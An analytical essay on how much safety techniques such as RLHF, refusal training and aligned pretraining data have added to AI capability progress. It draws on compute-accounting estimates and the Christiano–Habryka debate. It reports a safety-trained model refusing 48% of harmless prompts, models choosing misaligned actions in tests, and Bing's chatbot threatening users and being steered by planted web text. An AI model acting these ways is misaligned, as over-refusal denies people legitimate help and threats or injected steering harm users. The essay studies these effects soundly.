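*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on reinforcement learning. The model practises on its own answers, which largely avoids the problem of training on text worded unlike its own. After a brief warm-up on 100 prompts, the model answers harmful questions and earns separate rewards for recognising the danger as it reasons, keeping harmful content out of both reasoning and answer, keeping the two consistent, and offering useful advice with a refusal. Sun and colleagues call these rewards verifiable, but GPT-4o assigns them using written guidance for each prompt, so they are closer to AI feedback with rubrics. The training also includes mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check.

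A further step prevents the two kinds of training from working against each other. Let s be the change to the model's parameters that would most improve safety, and r the change that would most improve reasoning. If the two conflict, meaning that their dot product s·r is negative, the method replaces s with:

s′ = s − (s·r / |r|²) r

This removes the part of s that points against r. In a model with two parameters, if r is (1, 0) and s is (−1, 2), then s′ is (0, 2). Safety training then changes only the second parameter, because the change to the first would have damaged reasoning. The guarantee against such damage holds only for very small steps, and r comes from a sample of problems, so some loss remains possible.

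The table shows average scores on five tests of mathematics, code and knowledge for three Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output.

| Parameters | Before safety training | Imitation of STAR-1 | Reinforcement learning with one safety reward | SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 43.5 | 44.2 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 61.5 | 61.8 | 64.8 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 | 68.7 | 72.5 | 73.8 |

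All of the methods caused much smaller losses than Huang and colleagues found. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a single safety reward lowered scores by 1 to 4 points, and SAVeR² stayed within 1.5 points of the original model at every size. In the 7-billion-parameter model, leaving out the mathematics and programming problems lowered scores from 93.1 to 90.6 on MATH-500 and from 33.7 to 30.1 on LiveCodeBench. Leaving out the correction for conflicts had a similar effect on mathematics and a smaller one on code.

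Sun and colleagues overstate their result when they say the capability loss from safety training was effectively eliminated. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 6 points on LiveCodeBench, from 39.8 before safety training, and small gains on other tests hide most of this loss in the average. When the team applied the method to the full 671-billion-parameter R1, its MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

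SAVeR² also caused severe over-refusal. The original 7-billion-parameter model refused about 5% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. After SAVeR², it refused 48%, or 22% if the training included harmless prompts. The safety scores in the main comparison match those of the version trained without harmless prompts, so the 64.8 in the table appears to come from the model that refused 48% of them.

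### Alignment data in pretraining

Developers can also add safety data much earlier, during pretraining. Tice and colleagues tested whether a model picks up expectations about how AI systems behave from its pretraining text. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For one model, about 1% of the text consisted of synthetic documents, such as articles and stories, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. When asked to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action, the ordinary base model chose the misaligned one 45% of the time, while the model trained with the extra documents did so 9% of the time. Much of the difference remained after instruction tuning and DPO.

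The effect on capability was a modest loss. The table gives scores after post-training, in percent.

| Pretraining data | Average of 7 tests | MMLU | ARC Easy (science) | PIQA (physical common sense) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49 | 53 | 85 | 66 | 35 |
| Text about AI filtered out | 48 | 53 | 83 | 65 | 35 |
| Aligned-AI documents throughout | 45 | 51 | 74 | 55 | 30 |
| Aligned-AI documents in the last 10% | 47 | 47 | 83 | 58 | 37 |
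| Aligned-AI documents in the last 1% | 47 | 47 | 83 | 63 | 36 |

Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax. That is fair for the later additions, which used only a tenth as many synthetic documents and still gave most of the benefit. The loss of 11 points on two tests of simple reasoning is harder to dismiss, although the subject of the documents may not have caused it. The developers of the ordinary pretraining data had selected it partly for its effect on several of these benchmarks, so almost any addition might lower the scores. The order of the data also changed, which may have contributed. The team could not repeat the runs with other seeds because each model took about 20,000 hours of chip time. It also did not test an equal amount of synthetic text on an unrelated subject.

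### Training for beneficial behaviour

The most favourable results come from training that teaches a model how to answer well in difficult situations, with little emphasis on refusal. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora et al., 2026) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which a language model wrote realistic conversations in fields such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation was designed to test one of fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. In one, a user asks whether a medical study the assistant cited really exists. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response, and the model being trained was rewarded for meeting them.

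The team replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one trained from the same starting point, with the same compute, on only the standard data. The comparison therefore accounts for what the model could have learned from the data that was replaced, which the Tülu 3 ablation did not. The model trained on the conversations did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment, safety and health, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It was significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on three.

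Some of these gains are in usefulness. On one test of help with mental health, the score rose from 0.385 to 0.479. The model also did better on HealthBench, which is scored using doctors' criteria, especially in factual accuracy and avoiding errors. Health scores improved even when the team removed all health and science conversations from the new data. When it kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits, none of ten representative tests improved significantly, compared with seven under the original rewards. The benefit therefore came from what the training rewarded, and exposure to harder questions was not enough.

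The effect on ordinary capability tests was close to zero. BestHub's *What Drives AI Model Evolution*, a summary of the paper, reports that the model matched or exceeded the baseline in graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software engineering. It also reports that medical scores rose even when refusals were excluded, so the improvement did not come merely from declining to answer. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that the model responded as well as the baseline to prompts asking for careful medical advice, although it had become harder to steer towards harmful advice.

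### When the effect is a cost, nil or a gain

Safety data reduces a model's capabilities when it is the only data in a whole stage of training, especially if the responses are short, repetitive and unlike the model's own. The loss comes mainly from forgetting, which developers can largely avoid by mixing in other tasks, using the model's own wording or changing fewer parameters. Over-refusal is a separate problem, which developers can address by adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A developer that fixes only the forgetting can end up with a model that keeps its benchmark scores but refuses many legitimate requests.

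Red-teaming and refusal data has almost no effect on general ability when it is a modest part of a varied mixture. This case matters most for products because Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 were trained this way. Large companies publish less about their mixtures, but OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes a similar outcome in reinforcement learning, with fewer mistaken refusals and no effect on common capability benchmarks.

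Gains appear when the behaviour that makes an answer safer also makes it better, such as admitting uncertainty in medicine. They show up in tests of advice and honesty, but hardly at all in mathematics or code. An estimate of how much safety research has added to benchmark scores should therefore count red-teaming and refusal data as roughly zero. The case is stronger that training for beneficial behaviour has made models more useful, but the evidence comes from one company's experiment and dates from 2026, so this training cannot explain much of the earlier progress.

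## The share of total frontier progress

Whether the gains described so far are a large share of AI's progress depends on how fast everything else was improving. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Better algorithms have also cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of roughly two to six a year. Researchers combine these trends into one quantity:

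effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

Software efficiency is the factor by which the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen since some reference year. It usually covers better data as well as better algorithms. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency, so each factor's share of the growth is calculated from logarithms. If physical compute grows fivefold and efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows thirtyfold, and software accounts for log 6 / log 30, or 53%, of the growth. If physical compute still grows fivefold but efficiency only doubles, software's share is log 2 / log 10, or 30%.

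### Compute against software

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated software progress from 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They compared how well the models predicted standard collections of text, such as Wikipedia articles, and fitted a formula for the error:

error = (A / N^α) × exp(−at) + (B / D^β) × exp(−bt)

N is the number of parameters, D the amount of training text and t the time in years. The first term is the error from the model's limited size, and the second is the error from limited data. The constants a and b measure how quickly better software reduces each error.

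The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months. Extended over 2014 to 2023, this trend amounts to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute therefore accounts for 58% of the combined growth. A separate calculation using Shapley values attributed 60–95% of the improvement in prediction to compute.

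Ho and colleagues (2024) chose to measure only pretraining, so RLHF's share of progress in their study is zero. Even if they had included RLHF, their measure would probably have counted against it, since the InstructGPT models often got worse at predicting ordinary text.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimated how much training compute, release period and developer contributed to the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test. For the best models, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. Over about two years, software progress shared by all developers had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

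The figure for the best models probably overstates the role of compute in recent progress. The comparison starts with Meta's Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had already released the stronger GPT-4, and ends with GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training. Compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between the two, far more than two years of fivefold annual growth would produce.

This analysis could also count RLHF's effect under different categories. If developers adopted it during the period, its effect would count as shared progress. One company's skill at RLHF would count as that company's "secret sauce", and a good result in a single model would go into the unexplained remainder. If every model in the sample already used RLHF, the analysis could not detect its contribution.

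### Better algorithms or better data

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small models with and without improvements such as newer optimisers and ways of encoding word order. Together, the improvements they tested produced less than a tenfold gain at this scale.

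Most of the remaining gain seems to come from two changes that help more in larger training runs. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's efficiency advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold within the experiments, and extrapolating to 2023 compute levels gives 352-fold. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, which gave a 3.7-fold gain. On a log scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain that Gundlach and colleagues can account for.

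The total depends on a very long extrapolation, since the largest test models had only 29 million parameters. An earlier version of the calculation gave more than 20,000, which Anson Ho of Epoch AI quotes in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

Gundlach and colleagues exclude instruction tuning and Constitutional AI from their measure because these methods make a model more useful without making pretraining more efficient. The value of safety techniques may also grow with scale, in which case part of the gain from them should be credited to the added compute. Anson Ho suggests that RLHF would have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2 and probably became very important at the scale of GPT-4. Anthropic's early results fit this view, since RLHF lowered benchmark scores for small models and raised them for large ones.

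The experiments also show how much separate gains can overlap. The gains from the individual improvements multiply to 21.7x, but the improvements together gave only 7.9x. On a log scale, if each technique got full credit for its separate gain, the shares would add up to 149% of the combined gain.

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from data. Beren Millidge (2025) argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, drawing on experience in the field, without measurements. Millidge noted that Alibaba's Qwen3 had almost the same design as Llama 2 but performed far better, and attributed the difference to training data aimed at the tasks that benchmarks measure. He proposed testing this by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

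*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, September 8, 2026) reports a small version of this experiment. Patel and Han took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data was equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute and newer recipes to a 3.7-fold increase, so data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

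Patel and Han describe the gains from the recipe and the data as mostly independent, because adding the two effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. Measured in compute, though, the gains overlap a good deal. The newest recipe and data together improved efficiency by 57% a year, or about 15-fold over six years, while multiplying their separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would give 44-fold.

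The result may not hold for leading models. Large models may depend less on careful filtering of their training text, and Patel and Han think research on model design mattered mainly because it made very large training runs possible. The experiment also covers only pretraining. The newer collections drew on more of the web and were better filtered, so no part of the 12-fold gain came from human feedback or the other safety techniques.

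### The gap in post-training

Anson Ho collected the main estimates of software progress, which range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. None fully accounts for improvements in post-training, because developers publish too little about how much compute they spend on it. His own best guess, which does include post-training, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. He warns that his guess might change from one day to the next.

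Other recent work leaves the range about as wide. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated about 6-fold a year from their combined scale of 38 benchmarks, but the result ranged from 1- to 50-fold depending on which family of Llama models they used to measure the effect of compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a 16- to 60-fold yearly reduction in the compute later developers need to match an existing capability. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that published estimates differ by an order of magnitude.

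Some of these numbers look alike but measure different things. For example, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also gives a figure of 10-fold a year, but for all effective compute, including gains from better chips and higher spending.

Incomplete measurement of post-training can make a technique's share of progress look too low or too high. A study that measures only pretraining counts none of the gain from RLHF. Dividing that gain by a total that leaves out most post-training makes RLHF's share too large.

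### The gain from reasoning models

Reasoning models are the best-measured recent advance in post-training. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, estimated their compute-equivalent gain (CEG) in three steps:

1. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's ordinary GPT models.
2. They used the curve to find how much compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model's score.
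3. They divided this by the compute of the ordinary model from which the reasoning model probably came.

On the science benchmark GPQA, OpenAI's o1 had a CEG of about 9 relative to GPT-4o. Across GPQA and two mathematics benchmarks, the estimates for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models centred on about 10.

To separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking, Ho and Berg compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking turned off and then on. Training and longer thinking contributed about equally. Because CEGs multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain is about 3.2x from each.

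About 10% of the benchmarks examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. Progress was slight, for instance, in creative writing and in guessing where a photograph was taken. Most benchmarks have clear right answers, which suits reasoning models, so the share of real work that benefits little may be larger.

The philosopher Toby Ord objects that this kind of progress makes each answer more expensive. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes Ord's argument that reinforcement learning helps mainly by enabling models to make good use of longer answers. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times as much thinking raised the score on the AIME mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times the compute (100 × 100) to match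 the gain from thinking.

Ho and Berg's data partly supports this objection. Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much text as its predecessor, so part of the gain they assign to training may come from longer answers. The training half of the CEG is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

In its reply, Epoch AI argues that the extra cost doesn't last, because the price of a given capability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens in April 2025 but only 5 million in December. This addresses the worry about permanent expense, but not the point that longer thinking produced much of the original gain. Epoch AI also considers the figure of 10,000 weak, because it comes from slopes through a few points on charts without numbers on one axis.

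Reasoning models also show that the share depends heavily on the period measured. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the base model of GPT-4o, so all of its gains for 18 months came from post-training. If that is right, pretraining compute contributed nothing to OpenAI's progress in that period, whereas Mertens and colleagues found a share of 80–90% for compute. But Ho and Berg thought that o3 might have been built on the newer GPT-4.1, and some of the gain from post-training came from using more compute for it.

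### Which parts of reasoning training come from safety research

A reasoning model combines methods with different origins.

| Part | Link to safety research |
|---|---|
| Imitation of worked solutions | Mixed, as for instruction tuning in general |
| Rewards for answers that a program can check | None in their purpose |
| Methods for applying reinforcement learning to a language model | Indirect, through RLHF |
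| Rewards for each correct step | Direct, but DeepSeek abandoned them for R1 |
| Preference training for helpfulness and safety | Direct for RLHF and AI feedback, indirect for DPO |
| Longer thinking | None |

The gains in mathematics and code come mainly from rewarding models for checked answers and letting them think longer, so the strongest case for crediting safety research with these gains is indirect, through RLHF.

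The stages of training also overlap in subject matter. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) notes that Olmo 3's developers included a significant amount of mathematics and reasoning data in instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Preference training may therefore have contributed to the model's reasoning ability as well.

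### A share in logarithms

If software efficiency grows by a factor of g each year for T years, a technique's share of the growth is:

share = log(CEG) / (T × log g)

Ho and colleagues (2024) used the same calculation for the transformer. They estimated its CEG at about 7 and compared it with a total gain of about 20,000, which gives a share of log 7 / log 20,000, or 20%.

Anson Ho's best guess is that software efficiency grows 10-fold a year, or 1,000-fold in three years. At that rate, a technique with a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 10 accounts for a third of three years' software progress, one with a CEG of 3.2 for a sixth, and one with a CEG of 1 for none. Safety research gets a third of that progress if it is credited with everything about reasoning models, a sixth if it is credited with the training but not the longer thinking, and none if a distant connection to RLHF doesn't count.

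A third and a sixth are upper limits on safety research's share of the gain from reasoning, because they are calculated as if safety research deserved all the credit for work that others also did. The result also depends heavily on the growth rate. The last two columns of the table include growth in training compute, at fivefold a year, in the total.

| Software gain per year | Software gain in three years | Share of software progress, CEG 10 | Share of software progress, CEG 3.2 | Share of all progress, CEG 10 | Share of all progress, CEG 3.2 |
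|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 111% | 56% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 27 | 70% | 35% | 28% | 14% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 33% | 17% | 20% | 10% |
| 50 | 125,000 | 20% | 10% | 14% | 7% |

A share of 111% is impossible, so if software efficiency really doubled each year, the CEG of reasoning models must be below 10 on whatever measure produced that growth rate. The last two columns vary less because growth in compute makes up a large part of the total. They also give the share of all progress that a technique could explain. At the central estimate, that share is only a fifth, even with full credit for reasoning models.

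The CEG and the growth rate have to use the same measure of capability. Measured by preference ratings, RLHF had a CEG of over 130, which would be more than 70% of three years' software progress. Instruction tuning and RLHF together had a CEG of 3,900, which would be 120%. But the tenfold growth rate comes mainly from benchmarks, on which RLHF's CEG was often close to 1 and its share therefore close to zero. A fair calculation for usefulness would need a growth rate based on people's preferences, which none of the estimates above provides.

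The share also depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports an acceleration on three measures focused on programming and mathematics, but no acceleration on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Reasoning training would get a large share of recent progress on the first three and perhaps a small share on WeirdML, although the WeirdML data from before reasoning models covers only about a year.

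A one-time gain counts toward progress only in the period when developers adopted the technique. OpenAI was already using RLHF in 2022, so a comparison that starts with ChatGPT has RLHF's initial gain in its baseline. A one-time gain is also a smaller share of progress over a longer period. If software progress is tenfold a year, a CEG of 10 accounts for a third of it over three years and a sixth over six years.

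### What leading developers disclose

To replace these illustrations with a measurement, outsiders would need scores for a leading base model and its finished version, along with ablations of the training stages between them. In 2023, OpenAI published both sets of scores for GPT-4 on exams.

The companies' accounts of their 2026 models describe alignment as part of the whole training process. In the announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. The model's system card, a report on its safety and abilities, describes alignment improvements ranging from the choice of pretraining data to grading during reinforcement learning. Comparing the base and finished models would therefore no longer isolate alignment work, because some of it is already in the base model.

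Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 compares it with Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but lacks Fable 5's additional safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Fable 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 where the safeguards did not intervene, and about as well as the older Opus 4.8 where they did. This comparison measures how much the safeguards reduced capability. It does not measure the effect of RLHF or AI feedback, because those methods would have shaped the weights that both models share.

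Anthropic also trains "helpful-only" versions of its models. It reports in the Claude Opus 5 system card that the helpful-only version could not run an online influence campaign on its own and that the fully trained version refused to try. Running both versions on ordinary benchmarks would show how much harmlessness training reduces capability. It would not show how much preference training for helpfulness adds, because the helpful-only version presumably had that training too.

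An ablation also means little to outsiders unless they know what the rest of the training involved. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* lists the architecture, training data and methods of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed. Outsiders need base-model scores to tell how much post-training added to a model, and ablations to divide that gain among preference training, AI feedback and rewards for checked answers. Ho and Berg had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only reasoning training added. If Anthropic also made other improvements, part of the gain Ho and Berg credited to reasoning came from those improvements.

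## Would the gains have come anyway?

Full ablations from a leading company would show what each technique adds to its models, but not what the company would have used if safety researchers had never developed RLHF. Anyone who wants to know that has to argue from history. Most of the argument concerns ChatGPT, because OpenAI trained it with RLHF and its success brought more money into AI.

### The 2023 dispute

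Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), published about two months after ChatGPT's release, responds to the charge that this work hastened dangerous systems by making AI more profitable. It argues that RLHF did not yet matter much to companies' revenue, because imitation learning worked nearly as well and cruder methods could fix many obvious faults. It also argues that the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody would develop it. Christiano added that safety researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up, so their accidental capability gains should be a small part of total progress, though he acknowledged that the details of a particular case could overturn this last argument.

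His chief critic in the comments, Oliver Habryka, thought ChatGPT was such a case. He thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and so deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He also denied that the result was inevitable. He said that in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other capabilities-focused lab had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI. The gap was actually almost two and a half years, which helps his argument.

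ChatGPT differed from GPT-3 in more than RLHF. It came from the GPT-3.5 series, and Christiano pointed to significant improvements between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. He said ChatGPT also succeeded because OpenAI had trained it to converse with ordinary users, it was easy to try, and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He expected that training the model to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

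OpenAI's release dates don't show how much the chat interface mattered. The company had offered developers text-davinci-002, an instruction-following model, through its API for months without attracting much public attention, but that model had not been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The first GPT-3.5 model that had, text-davinci-003, came out on November 28, 2022, so the public had only two days to react to an RLHF model of this quality before ChatGPT offered one in a free chat window.

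### Imitation against RLHF

Those two davinci models are the usual evidence on whether imitation would have been good enough. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate good answers, and trained text-davinci-003 with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* compared them on several tasks. Scale had supplied the human feedback for the newer model, so it had an interest in a favourable result.

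Two models, text-davinci-002 and its RLHF-trained successor text-davinci-003, classified 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 got 91.6% right and text-davinci-003 got 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews. Without examples, text-davinci-003's accuracy was more than 30% higher than text-davinci-002's, and about level with what text-davinci-002 had achieved with examples. Anthropic's early RLHF models had shown a similar pattern, improving only when the prompt had no examples. text-davinci-003 was also much better at writing rhyming verse. Its one-sentence summaries averaged 42 words, compared with 23 for text-davinci-002.

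Christiano said the difference between the two models was real but modest. Another commenter, who had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 and gotten poor results, found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue from the first day.

The comparison is a poor guide to what would have happened without RLHF research, because text-davinci-002 itself benefited from it. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post, corrected a widespread belief that the model had gone through RLHF, but also quoted OpenAI's statement that its deployed InstructGPT models used the same human feedback data. According to the discussion below the post, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on answers written by people and on model answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI's Jan Leike said these model answers came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. Some of those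 earlier models may have gone through RLHF.

The difference between the davinci models therefore measures, at best, what reinforcement learning added once OpenAI already had human ratings and tuned models. It may not measure even that, because OpenAI said it generally trained each model on the best data available at the time, so the two may have had different pretraining. The comparison could therefore understate the value of human feedback research and also overstate the value of the reinforcement learning step.

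InstructGPT gives a cleaner comparison. Raters preferred its RLHF model to the model trained only on example answers 73% of the time. "Nearly as well" therefore overstates how well imitation does on rater preference. It is more accurate for benchmark scores, which RLHF hardly changed.

Habryka found a second natural experiment in February 2023, when Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine. The chatbot, also called Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it on chat transcripts without RLHF. Habryka concluded that imitation, the next best method, had produced an economically unviable product. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix it with more imitation and no RLHF, its failures would remain far worse than ChatGPT's.

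The experiment has several flaws. Branwen's account of the training was a guess. Another commenter on Christiano's post thought Microsoft had simply trained the model badly, because it repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had RLHF. Bing also read web pages, so users could plant text online to steer it. Microsoft later confirmed that the chatbot ran on GPT-4, a stronger model than ChatGPT's. "Unviable" also proved too strong, because Microsoft limited the length of conversations and kept the service open. Christiano had expected companies to find crude fixes of this kind.

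Still, average scores can miss the kind of bad answers Bing gave. A commenter guessed that imitation and RLHF differ only modestly in how well they produce good answers but more in how well they prevent bad ones, and that a company's decision to release a product depends largely on the bad ones. If so, two models with similar benchmark scores could have very different commercial value once hostile users have access to them. RLHF could plausibly have mattered more to ChatGPT for this reason than the Yelp reviews suggest, but nobody in the dispute had data on it.

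Character.AI, a service for conversations with invented characters, may be evidence that a chatbot could please users without RLHF. Users liked it, and it seemed to rely on prompts and imitation of role-play dialogue. But the commenter who suggested it admitted that its underlying models might have gone through RLHF too. Later open chat models are no better as evidence, because many of them were trained to imitate answers from OpenAI's models, which had already gone through RLHF.

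### Who else was working on it

For instruction tuning, the case for independent invention is strong. In September 2021, Google published FLAN, a model trained on about 60 existing language data sets rewritten as instructions. Google's aim was to improve the model's performance on kinds of task it had not been trained on. In October 2021, BigScience, an open research collaboration, published T0, which used a similar method to get the same kind of generalisation from a much smaller model. Both groups published before OpenAI released its InstructGPT results in early 2022, and neither presented its work as safety research.

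However, OpenAI said in January 2022 that customers had been testing its instruction-following models for more than a year, so the FLAN and T0 researchers could have known that such a product existed. Their models also did worse than OpenAI's on customers' requests. But they lacked a fairly small collection of realistic requests with good answers, and any company with paying customers had a reason to collect something similar. Competitors probably would not have needed many years to do so.

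The evidence that others would have invented RLHF is weaker. Habryka overlooked Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind announced in September 2022, when he claimed that only OpenAI and Anthropic had working systems. *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF* (2023) lists Sparrow beside ChatGPT and Claude as a prominent use of RLHF. But Sparrow is not evidence of independent invention, because DeepMind's safety team had helped to develop RLHF in 2017. Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of the Sparrow paper, had also started OpenAI's team for applying RLHF to language models before he moved to DeepMind. Habryka had asked for examples from organisations with no such ties to Christiano's work, and none of the three chatbots meets that condition.

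Christiano based his argument more on John Schulman than on a rival lab. He believed that Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and he argued that Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good anyway. Schulman had led the development of PPO, a general reinforcement learning algorithm that InstructGPT later used. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it removed an obstacle to commercial use. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

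Neither man could prove what Schulman would have done, but Christiano's argument is stronger. The ingredients were public by 2020: academics had trained agents on human comparisons before 2017, PPO was a standard tool, and GPT-3 had shown that language models were worth the effort. At least one commercial lab would very likely have combined them within a few years.

The early start may also have saved less time than the dates suggest. Christiano and Alec Radford tried RLHF on language models in mid-2017, before OpenAI had transformers, and the results did not justify a larger attempt. OpenAI's team finished its first language project in 2019. Christiano later said that most work building on RLHF had not worked well with GPT-3 and only started working with later models. He considered this the best argument that the early research had little impact, since researchers could have waited until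 models were ready.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards would probably have been developed without RLHF. It builds on RLHF's infrastructure, but rewarding correct answers is where reinforcement learning ordinarily starts, and it needs no human raters. Labs that had already trained systems to win at Go and video games would probably have tried the same approach on mathematics once their language models could sometimes solve the problems. RLHF may have brought that forward by months.

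### From dollars to weeks

Habryka supported his $10 billion figure with a rough calculation. He put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including internal spending by large companies, and guessed that $50–125 billion of this depended on how well products did. ChatGPT would need to account for 8–20% of that for its impact to reach $10 billion. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact, or about $5 billion, to RLHF. When analysts reported that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

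Christiano at first called the claim totally unreasonable, because if every comparable event got this much credit, the effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment. He later withdrew part of this objection. Independent effects add up in squares, so 100 events that each move investment up or down by $10 billion produce a typical variation of only:

√(100 × 10²) = $100 billion

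Once he understood how broadly Habryka defined investment, he was also willing to accept an increase of 2–5%. Another commenter thought the total was too high, because with $50 billion each, four technology companies could each hire and equip about 55,000 new staff, when their whole workforces numbered 100,000–200,000. This commenter guessed $50 billion for the major companies together. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for startups and new organisations gives $150 billion, of which $10 billion is about 7%.

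The remaining disagreement was over how much sooner the money would bring advanced AI. Christiano estimated that an increase of 2–5% would bring it forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. Overall, he estimated that skipping the ChatGPT release would have delayed advanced AI by 1–4 weeks, while Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks.

A simple calculation shows where the gap comes from. If investment is higher by a fraction s for one year, then:

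weeks gained = 52 × s × k

Here k is the progress that an extra dollar buys, relative to the average dollar.

| Value of an extra dollar (k) | Investment up 2% | Investment up 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Half the average | 0.5 weeks | 1.3 weeks |
| Average | 1.0 weeks | 2.6 weeks |
| Three times the average | 3.1 weeks | 7.8 weeks |
| Five times the average | 5.2 weeks | 13 weeks |

Christiano's figure of less than a week for one year implies a k below about 0.4 at the upper end of the range. That makes sense if the field lacks skilled people more than it lacks money. Habryka guessed that k was between 3 and 5, because much of the new money would go directly into the race for general AI rather than into applications. He also saw some chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between Google and Microsoft, and he expected part of the extra investment to last. His assumptions about k and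 permanence explain nearly all of the difference between the estimates, and neither man had measurements for them.

Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks also depends on his expectation that the public would soon have discovered how capable language models were, probably by the release of GPT-4. If people had remained unimpressed for two more years, the delay would have been longer. He said he had not thought much about the number.

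Most importantly, both estimates concern a decision to release a product, and RLHF research was only one reason the product succeeded. If RLHF deserves half the credit, as Habryka thought, Christiano's range falls to between half a week and two weeks, and Habryka's falls to at least four to eight weeks. If a chatbot trained by imitation would have been received about as well, as Christiano thought, RLHF's contribution is close to zero on either estimate.

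In a footnote he added long after the post, Christiano made what he called wild guesses about his own effect. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020 and had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

### Replaceable work can still have an effect

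One commenter saw a dilemma in Christiano's defence. If others would have developed RLHF anyway, the research achieved nothing for safety, and if they would not have, the research was responsible for the acceleration. Habryka similarly complained that some of the people who now called RLHF inevitable had earlier justified their work on it by saying that it might not otherwise be developed.

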